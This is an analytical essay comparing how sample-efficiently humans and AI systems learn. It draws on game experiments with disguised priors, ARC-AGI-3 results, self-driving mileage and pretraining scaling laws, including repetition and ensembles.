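If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge stops being useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew the game to hide different kinds of familiar cues, but kept the layout, goal and shortest route the same. They had 120 people play each version without telling them the goal.

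| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Meanings reversed, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
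| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these cues about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

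To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a curiosity-driven program on a smaller game with the same kinds of change. It did about equally well whether or not they hid the objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces, so visual clutter does not explain why people slowed down. The program took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, whose design includes an assumption about visual similarity.

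Even without familiar cues, people needed far fewer actions than the program. In another small game, they needed about 3,000 actions when it looked normal and about 6,500 when it didn't, while the program needed about 4 million in both cases. The human advantage therefore fell from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. But the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character, and that games have goals. The remaining advantage could come from this knowledge or from a better way of learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

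The experiment also cannot separate what people inherited through evolution from what they learned in childhood. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, but the general cues whose removal hurt performance most are also the ones that infants master first. Babies can pick out objects at around two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. The earliest abilities are the most likely to be innate, although babies can learn a good deal in two months.

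Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a game that showed a robot and a princess, all 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much.

### Giving prior knowledge to machines

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, building human assumptions into a program called EMPA. The assumptions are that a game contains several kinds of object, that contact between two kinds has a consistent effect, such as pushing or destroying, and that some conditions win or lose the game. EMPA searches for the rules that best explain its observations, deliberately brings together objects it has not yet seen touch, and plans its moves in its own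 simulation of the game.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people and with DDQN, a later version of DQN, on 90 games. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and had not solved the others after a million.

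A commenter on Knoche's essay concludes from the two experiments that much of the human advantage comes from priors and little from the learning method. In one experiment, people do badly when their priors stop working. In the other, EMPA, a program built from well-known methods, does about as well as people once it has similar priors. Another commenter objects that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so its success doesn't show what deep learning could do with a good prior.

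EMPA also had help that no infant gets. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see. It expressed its hypotheses in a language that people had designed for writing such games, so the true rules were among those it could consider. For games with ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules. By the formula from learning theory, about 900 examples would be enough to find a set that is right nine times in ten, with 95% confidence. A game breaks some of the formula's assumptions, so this is only a rough indication of how much the language had narrowed the problem before play began. Outside such games, nobody can supply a list of possible rules that is sure to include the true ones.

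EMPA needed deliberate exploration as well as its prior. When the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves, EMPA failed badly at games that require a long series of correct steps. They attribute human priors to a combination of evolution, development and culture, without estimating how much each contributes.

A network can also acquire a prior through training, without anyone writing it out. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moving patterns before showing them any text. Each pattern fills a 12-by-12 grid, and every cell changes according to the cells around it. Each sequence follows a new random rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. The patterns contain no words and no facts about the world.

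After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned ordinary text 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models trained from scratch. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 4 to 6% lower in most tests. The patterns even worked better as a first stage of training than 1.6 billion tokens of good web text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones.

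This supports the idea that a short description can produce a useful prior, because a tiny program generates patterns that help shape gigabytes of parameters. But the gain is very small compared with the human advantage. In the previous section, the lowest ratio of a frontier model's training data to the words a person encounters was 25,000. Closing that gap would take about 22 separate improvements of 1.6 times, each multiplying the last. The gain grew with model size, from 1.3 times at 1.6 billion parameters to 1.6 times at 3 billion, but nobody knows how far that trend continues.

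Unlike these experiments, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, includes natural selection. Its networks trained briefly in each generation, and those that performed best after training passed on their starting parameters, with small random changes. After 4,000 generations, the networks still performed poorly at the end of the usual short training period, but selection had made them better at learning, and they learned the task quickly when they trained for somewhat longer.

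The evolution argument depends on this, but reviewers for the journal eLife raised serious doubts. The networks inherit all their parameters. One reviewer finds this implausible as a model of evolution, and the genome is too small to store the equivalent for a brain. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that train a little, receive some random noise and train again without selection, since selection may have contributed nothing. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned, whereas human ancestors never practised most of what people learn today.

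### Skills too recent for evolution

Sutskever proposes a way to tell an inherited prior from a better learning method. Evolution may have prepared people to quickly learn things their ancestors did for millions of years, but if they are just as quick to learn something that hardly existed until recently, they probably have a better way of learning. He told Patel that evolution prepared people well for vision, hearing and movement, but probably not for language, mathematics or programming.

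Language is the most doubtful item on that list because it is far older than algebra and programming, which are better tests. Programming is less than a century old, so no one can have inherited a prior specific to it.

People could still be using older abilities for mathematics and programming, such as following rules, planning several steps ahead and keeping track of objects. Mathematicians and programmers also invented their notations for human readers and dropped the ones that proved too confusing, so a model has to learn from symbols designed to suit people. And people aren't obviously quick to learn these subjects. School algebra takes years of lessons, and most adults have never learned to program. Sutskever agrees that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and programming, but he maintains that people are better at learning both.

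Driving is a weaker test than it seems of how efficiently people learn without evolution's help, because it relies on seeing and moving, which are much older than cars. Sutskever remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home and seen little variety. Patel argues that even if all 16 years of a teenager's life count as preparation, self-driving companies have needed at least a thousand times as much data. That holds for Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles per hour, that is over 3,000 times the roughly 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo's cars have driven only about 200 million miles without a human driver, which is roughly 70 times the teenager's waking hours at the same speed, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company necessarily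 trains on every mile its cars drive.

A good test would need a new task that old abilities don't help with. The fully disguised video game comes closest. People playing it wandered almost at random and died 40 times, which suggests people do well at recent skills largely because those skills resemble older ones. They still finished the game within half an hour, but it was too hard for any learning program the researchers had, so there is no machine score to compare with theirs.

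Sutskever's test can at most rule out priors for particular skills, because evolution could also have produced a general ability to learn, which would help with algebra as much as with hunting. Forecasts about AI depend more on how much of our evolutionary inheritance developers would have to rediscover. If it is mainly one compact learning method, a small group could find it suddenly, as Byrnes expects. If it consists of thousands of innate rewards and wiring rules, each tuned by selection, developers will probably have to recover it piece by piece or replace it with more training. In either case, the poor marginal ratio would still need a separate explanation.

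## How many examples a pretrained model needs for something new

A pretrained model already has a prior from its training, so if it learns a new skill slowly, the head start people get from evolution and childhood doesn't explain why. How quickly it learns depends on how it is taught. The best models of late 2026, given only a prompt, master small unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do. When developers instead teach a model a profession by changing its parameters, they still need far more material than a student would.

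### What an example in a prompt does

GPT-3's results in 2020 made in-context learning famous. When researchers tested it on adding two three-digit numbers, it was right 34% of the time with no worked example, 66% with one and 80% with a few dozen. Nobody could learn addition from a single sum, so GPT-3 must have learned most of its addition in pretraining, and the example mostly showed it what kind of answer to give.

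A model's parameters stay the same while it reads a prompt. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and the attention layers make the activations for later tokens depend on those for earlier ones. Different examples in the prompt therefore produce different activations and different answers. Knoche mentions a contested hypothesis that attention performs something close to gradient descent, changing the activations instead of the parameters.

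Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a more abstract account. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. It can treat the examples in a prompt as evidence in the same way:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task)

The last term is the model's prior over tasks, and the term before it is how well a task explains the examples. If pretraining has made the right task plausible, a few examples are enough to identify it.

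Other researchers dispute this account. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones and found that performance on many tasks hardly fell. Apparently the examples had conveyed the topic and format, and the rule came from pretraining. This result is still compatible with the model inferring a task. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raised a more technical objection. A Bayesian learner's average prediction should not drift when it is given data it has generated itself, but they found that the predictions of several language models did.

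The disagreement matters because selecting a familiar task is much easier than learning an unfamiliar one. A model that could only select among familiar tasks would fail at any job that required something pretraining had not covered.

### From one example to four

In the number game, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that follow a hidden rule and judges which other numbers belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) uses the game to compare people, language models and an explicit Bayesian calculation.

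The calculation shows how a few examples can be so informative. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. Both are even numbers and both are powers of two. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, starting from 2, so someone picking at random from the smaller set is far more likely to pick these two:

(1/6)² ÷ (1/50)² ≈ 69

Before accounting for the prior, the two examples favour powers of two by 69 to 1. One example would favour them by about 8 to 1, and four by about 4,800 to 1.

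Bazigaran and Sohn gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of one to four example numbers and asked ten times, for every number from 1 to 100, whether it belonged with each set. At least nine people had judged each number in an earlier study. When shown a single number such as 15, people thought nearby numbers and other multiples of five might belong too, while the model mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Across all the sets, the model's answers were further than people's from a Bayesian calculation, scoring 0.56 against people's 0.36 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. With four examples, the model came about as close as people did.

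The model's answers best matched those of a learner that ignores the prior and chooses whichever set makes the examples most probable. Such a learner cannot generalise from one example, because the set containing only that number always makes the example most probable. Given 15 and 70, it does better. It prefers the multiples of five up to 100 to the whole numbers from 15 to 70, because a set of 20 numbers makes the examples more probable than a set of 56.

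This is a small but real difference in sample efficiency. It may also reflect how the model understood the question, since the instructions were minimal and a cautious player could reasonably say that one number proves nothing. The other models tested, including GPT-4o, generalised even less well, but all of them are old by the standards of late 2026.

### Tutorials and a grammar book

Most human learning uses explanations as well as examples. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could learn chess openings from 48 online lessons, about 15 hours in all, with no change to their parameters.

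Their system turns the videos into a textbook. It first looks for questions that a video answers but the model gets wrong without help. It then writes chapters, quizzes the model on them, and rewrites any chapter that led to a mistake, keeping the new version only if the score improves. To answer a new question, the model reads the table of contents and opens at most three chapters. The researchers tested the system with 110 multiple-choice questions based on videos it had not seen.

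| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own knowledge | 37% |
| Search through transcripts of 48 videos | 37% |
| Textbook made from 12 videos | 48% |
| Textbook made from 24 videos | 57% |
| Textbook made from 48 videos | 65% |

Access to the transcripts alone did not help, so the benefit came from working the material into usable notes. The notes also improved play. When GPT-5.2 played against itself with the textbook available to only one side, a chess program judged that side to be ahead in 69% of games after three moves and in 62.5% after five.

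Zhao and colleagues watched the same videos, answered the questions themselves, and did better than the models. They report that one good video was often enough for them to grasp an opening. They offer this comparison only as a rough reference, and it is a weak one because they designed the test.

The task was also easier for the models than it looks, because chess players have written about the Sicilian Defence for centuries and GPT-5.2 must have read about it in pretraining. A second experiment used tutorials for Photoshop 2026, where older knowledge should help less. After 16 videos, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 99% of the questions used to improve its notes, but only 50% of questions based on new videos, up from 21% without notes. The model learned something in a few hours that carried over to new videos, but much less than one would expect from its score on the familiar questions.

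Languages with almost no written record make a cleaner test. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia, is nearly absent from the internet. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models that were given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for overlap with a correct translation into Kalamang, and a person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, had reached about that person's level.

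The human score came from only one person. The models also may not have learned from the grammar as the result suggests. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The models learned from very little text, but they made poor use of the explanations, which a student would rely on.

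### Puzzles that no one has seen before

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns when stored knowledge is little help. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. On ARC-AGI-1, most systems stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 is harder, and the winner of its 2025 competition scored 24%. In December 2026 the winner scored 91%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

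These puzzles partly measure the ability to see. A person looking at the grid immediately notices shapes, symmetry and enclosed areas, whereas language models have usually received it as a string of numbers. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) instead treated each puzzle as an image and used a standard vision network. They trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, with no text, then trained it further on the examples in each new puzzle. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person's score.

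Some of the earlier human advantage therefore came from a visual prior and not from a better way of inferring rules. The visual prior doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the network had practised on many other ARC puzzles and the people had not.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on the number of actions. The Decoder gives the formula for each completed level:

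score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions count, so the amount of thinking between them doesn't affect the score.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch, March 2026 | Below 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with only its own notes, September 2026 | 62.7% |
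| GPT-6 Astra with its earlier reasoning kept, September 2026 | 99.9% |
| Winner of the offline competition, December 2026 | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with a special adapter, December 2026 | 100% |

These scores come from different sets of games and different hardware rules, so the offline winner's score is not directly comparable with the others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra worked out the mechanics of each game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. When it had only its notes to rely on, it cost less to run at the highest reasoning setting ($26,000) than at medium ($48,000), because more reasoning led to fewer moves.

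According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person had one attempt at a game and received the same information as the AI. But the designers revised or removed games that proved too hard, and kept only those that at least two people had beaten. The claim that humans can solve every game therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might fail several. The Decoder describes the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes it as the upper median, which is easier to match. A forum user, momom2, objects that the squared scoring formula penalizes slightly slower play too heavily and gives no credit for beating the baseline.

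None of this accounts for Astra's result, because the comparison with the median tester does not use the squared formula. In the small disguised game from the previous section, people needed thousands of actions and a program without pretraining needed millions. A pretrained model can now explore an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a person, so it is doing more than selecting a task it already knows.

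Smaller systems can do much of this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run an open model on a single graphics card. They try a few actions at a time and record which rules they have confirmed or rejected. They scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. One submission used parameters adjusted by reinforcement learning, but nobody trained the model on the test games.

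It is still unclear how far the result extends. Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar games, and keeping the test games secret only stops models from memorising particular answers. The games are also short and fully visible, and nothing moves until the player does.

### Learning that lasts beyond a session

Whatever a model learns from a prompt is lost when the session ends, unless something outside the model stores it. Forgetting can lower a model's score even within one game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

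A model can use notes to carry what it has learned into later sessions. Frieder's agents keep files that persist across prompts, and Zhao and colleagues' textbook, written with GPT-5.2, also helped models from three other companies. Making such a textbook costs about 38 cents per video. Unlike a human student, a model can be copied any number of times, and every copy can read the textbook.

But the model has to find the right chapter. In a separate test, the three chapters it chose included the correct opening only half the time. With the complete textbook, letting it open five chapters instead of three lowered its score from 72% to 66% because the extra material interfered. Each video also adds about 240 tokens to the table of contents, so a flat list would fill a million-token prompt after roughly 4,000 videos. The researchers suggest dividing the list into levels.

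Some knowledge may not fit into words. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) give the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The model cannot distinguish between levels of pain that round to the same number, so it cannot choose the ideal treatment for each one, however many such reports it reads. They prove that an error of this kind remains whenever the prompt carries too little information to tell the possible tasks apart. The theorem does not establish how common such tasks are, and it applies equally to a human doctor who gets only the number. Images or better records can reduce the problem.

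Developers change a model's parameters to make a skill permanent and available without notes. This takes much more practice, from about two dozen attempts at each task for AMD's small model to more than a million attempts at the one mathematics problem Wang and colleagues used.

A student's own attempts may matter more. A commenter on Knoche's essay points out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining learns from text that other people wrote for other purposes. The commenter expects training to shift towards models' own attempts and to become more sample-efficient as a result. But reinforcement learning already trains a model on its own attempts and still needs a great many of them, so such practice can be only part of the explanation.

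### A hundred professors or one manual

*The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel 2026, his data black hole essay under another title) illustrates the marginal gap with the example of learning a programming language. An educated person can learn one without a hundred professors preparing lessons, whereas AI developers hire experts on that scale to teach a model.

A reader in a Hacker News discussion of the essay argues that Patel should have compared a person learning a language to a model learning from its prompt, which can take just a few examples. The reader says that models learn new programming languages well this way. Knoche likewise says that a frontier model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface once and use it correctly, or adopt a project's conventions within a session.

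The reply is right about a model's first day with something new. A model that already knows dozens of programming languages can start using another from its manual, as an experienced programmer can. The results on ARC-AGI-3 make it hard to argue that models need thousands of examples before they can do anything new.

Patel has the better case about what happens next. After a year with a new language, a programmer has learned which features cause trouble, which error messages are misleading and how large programs go wrong. The model still starts each session with the manual and whatever notes it has kept. The Hacker News reader concedes that the limits of attention hurt in-context learning, and that it gets worse as the prompt fills up. Neither side gives data on how a model's skill in a new language grows over hundreds of hours of use.

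The number of experts is also an imperfect measure of how much a model needs to learn. Developers are paying for reliability across thousands of customers and unusual cases, which few individual professionals could offer. They also pay some of the experts to create ways to grade the model's attempts, while a person can often judge their own work without these. But if models could learn a profession from its textbooks and a few weeks of supervised work, companies would have a strong reason to teach them that way. Continued spending on experts suggests that models can't yet do this.

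### Thirty hours at the wheel

Teenagers typically learn to drive in 20 to 30 hours of practice, and 30 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour is 900 miles. The table compares Waymo's 200 million miles and Tesla's 10 billion first with that practice alone and then, as before, with all of a teenager's waking life.

| What counts as the teenager's experience | Waymo has | Tesla has |
|---|---|---|
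| 30 hours of practice | 220,000 times as much | 11 million times as much |
| All 93,000 waking hours up to age 16 | About 70 times as much | About 3,600 times as much |

The first row leaves out the teenager's earlier life. The second makes the cars look better than they should, because most of the hours it counts for the teenager had nothing to do with roads.

Mileage is a poor measure of how much practice a self-driving system needed. The system learns nothing new from most motorway miles, and companies keep driving after it has learned the basics. The cars also have to meet a higher standard than a teenager who has just passed a driving test, since new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones.

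Some of the miles serve to prove that the cars are safe. On American roads, someone dies roughly once every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car exactly that dangerous would still have a 5% chance of getting through them:

e^(−300/100) ≈ 0.05

A self-driving car that had learned to drive perfectly in thirty hours would need as many miles to prove its safety through fatality statistics as one that had learned slowly. There are other kinds of evidence for safety, but we should expect even an efficient learner to have a large total mileage.

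Knoche's main explanation is the size of the car's computer, because small networks generally need more data. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, and only if the rest of the software used none of it. A server for a frontier language model typically has about 70 times as much memory. By a crude comparison that counts each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses as a parameter, the brain is over 4,000 times as large as the car's network. Knoche thinks the computer's size also limits how reliable the car can become, however much driving data is used to train it.

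This explains why the network in the car might need so much data, but it doesn't show that a larger one would need as little as a teenager does. The size of the onboard computer doesn't prevent anyone from testing that. A company could train a huge network in a data centre and see whether it learned to drive in thirty hours before trying to fit it into a car. Waymo and Tesla already run large simulators in data centres for training.

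Byrnes maintains that no known general learning method could learn to drive from a teenager's data. He rejected in advance the replies that such a system would just be too big for a car or too expensive to train. Knoche replied that size is a major obstacle. The system he would bet on, a much larger EfficientZero V2, would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware, or at least 14 of those language-model servers for one car. So he doubts that this approach would be easier than what the companies do now, even with the right algorithm.

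Byrnes is right about existing systems, since nobody has shown one that learns to drive this way. His inference that companies would have done it if they could is weaker, because a method that needed a rack of servers in every car would be commercially useless. But a company could still use such a system to teach a smaller one, so the lack of a demonstration somewhat supports his inference. Driving remains the best everyday example of a skill that people learn with little practice by building on what they already know, which machines have not done so far.

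### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of the marginal comparison would use something invented after the model's training ended, such as a programming language with unfamiliar rules. The human group should have dozens of members and include experienced programmers, since the model has read a vast amount of code. The model and the humans would get the same manual, exercises and feedback. If the task included diagrams, the model should receive them in a form it can perceive well, so that the test did not end up measuring eyesight again.

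The researchers would count examples and practice attempts separately, and would report how much computation the model used. They would measure performance after 1, 10 and 100 hours of work, so that they could tell a quick start from steady improvement. After each stage, the model would begin a new session with only the notes it had chosen to keep, and the people would return a week later with theirs. In a second version, developers could update the model's parameters using only the same lessons and the model's own attempts.

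If the model fell behind in the first hour, the problem would be how it learns from examples, as it was in the number game. If it kept up at first but had fallen behind by the hundredth hour, its main weakness would be retaining and building on what it had learned, and better memory might be enough to fix that. If it kept pace throughout, Patel's argument would fail for work that people can teach through text. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar vehicle in a real-time simulator would show whether the result extended to skills like driving.

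## Whether larger models and more computation can replace data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. If computation could replace data, developers could make up for poor sample efficiency by using more of it. Knoche expects them to close most of the gap this way. Patel argues that making models larger, the simplest way to use more computation, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten.

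### What an infinitely large model would save

Researchers measure error in pretraining by the loss, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the actual next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model being too small, and the third from training on too little text. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted. The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained with its help.

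Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Making the model 1% larger shrinks the second term by about α percent. Paying for this with 1% less data enlarges the third term by about β percent. At the best balance the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. Under this condition, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, so their sum is (1 + β/α) times the data term.

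Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The parameter term disappears, and the developer can cut the data until the data term alone is as big as the two were together. Cutting the data by a factor s multiplies the data term by s^β, so:

s^β = 1 + β/α, and therefore s = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the saving is 8.5-fold. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a 7.1-fold saving. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the law to a different collection of text, with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives 7.1. Patel's factor of ten is therefore about right, though slightly high.

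By Patel's figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the brain has about twenty times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters. By the same method, a model twenty times as large would need a little under a quarter as much data. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

That conclusion goes beyond the formula, which describes how well models predict web text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even small language models from several years ago seem to predict the next token better than people do. People learn other things efficiently, such as driving or a new job, and the formula does not measure how fast a larger model would learn those.

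### Models that are small for their data

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of the training computation, because a small model is cheaper to run. The parameter term is then larger than the data term, so increasing the model's size can save more data. If the parameter term is r times the data term, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of (1 + r)^(1/β).

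Neither Patel nor the papers that supply the constants carry out this calculation. The table puts both sets of constants into the formula.

| Starting point | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance of size and data | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 15 times | 33 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 78 times | 166 times |
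| Any model whose parameter term is three times its data term | 130 times | 44 times |

Patel's limit of about ten therefore does not hold for every model. But the large savings in this table are partly due to how much text the small models used. By the corrected constants, an infinitely large model would still need about 90 billion tokens just to match the 8-billion-parameter one, 450 times the 200 million words a person might hear by age 20.

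The numbers below the first row are also fragile. The two fits describe many of the same training runs, yet their numbers differ by a factor of two or three. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β rounded to 0.28, and using that value changes the 130 in the last row to 141.

A more serious problem is that an infinitely large model is far outside the range of any experiment, and the law works worst for models that are large relative to their training data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter because the law fitted them badly. Some of those models had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions also get worse as the predicted runs become larger than those used to fit it.

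A newer law suggests that size would save less than Patel allows. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the old formula errs most when size and data are badly out of balance, because it treats them as independent. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, which lets size and data interact:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The formula for the saving stays the same, but the fitted exponents change. On one of the two sets of training runs, the data saved by making the model infinitely large, starting from the best balance of model size and data, falls from about 14-fold under the old law to about 8-fold under the new one. On the other set, it falls from about 8-fold to less than 3-fold. These figures are also calculated from published exponents, which have only two digits.

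Extra parameters can make a model worse when text is scarce, though both laws assume they never do. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with the usual methods, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training text that did not help with new text.

### Reading the same text again

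A developer who has run out of new text can train a model on the same text in several passes, called epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four epochs works nearly as well as training on the same total amount of new text. In their formula, the value of each additional epoch decays exponentially, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains.

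Four is not a universal number. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after R epochs:

R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D includes repeated tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to about five epochs, and at 300, about ten. A model that is small relative to its data therefore tolerates more repetition.

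This makes it hard to combine repetition with greater size. When Chai and Xiong kept the training text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For half a billion tokens of text, their fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at only 164 million parameters and about five epochs. Beyond that point, using more computation for either a larger model or more repetition increases the predicted loss.

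But Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, and better recipes extend the limit. Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They made two main changes.

The first change was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking a network's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training text. For the largest models, the best setting was more than 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, larger models again did better than smaller ones. The second change was to use an ensemble, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimated how much more text the usual recipe would need to match each result.

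| Method | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Measured |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Measured |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The factor of 2.29 doesn't contradict the 7 or 8 from the Chinchilla law, because the two have different baselines. The baseline for the 2.29 already used repetition and the best model size that the usual recipe allowed. The savings held up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount tested, and Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that they would persist beyond that. Frontier training sets are thousands of times larger, so applying the result to them is a long extrapolation.

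The methods may matter more in specialised fields, where text is scarce. Kim and colleagues further trained a small Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the original way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Smaller batches and repetition accounted for a little over half of the ensemble's improvement over the original method on the same 4 billion tokens, because the original settings suited a small dataset poorly.

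Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but its developer can train one small model on text that the ensemble generates. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained this way, kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble eight times its size. The extra computation is then needed only for training.

### Computation that takes years

Some of this computation takes a long time however many chips a developer owns. A model processes a batch of text before each adjustment of its parameters, and large batches let many chips work at once. But Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that small batches work better when text is repeated, probably because their more random adjustments make it harder for the model to memorise the text.

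Min trained models on a billion tokens. Choosing the best batch size raised the useful number of epochs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 20. Other changes, such as dividing the text into different sequences for every epoch, raised it to 32. For a model a tenth as large, the best number of epochs was 240.

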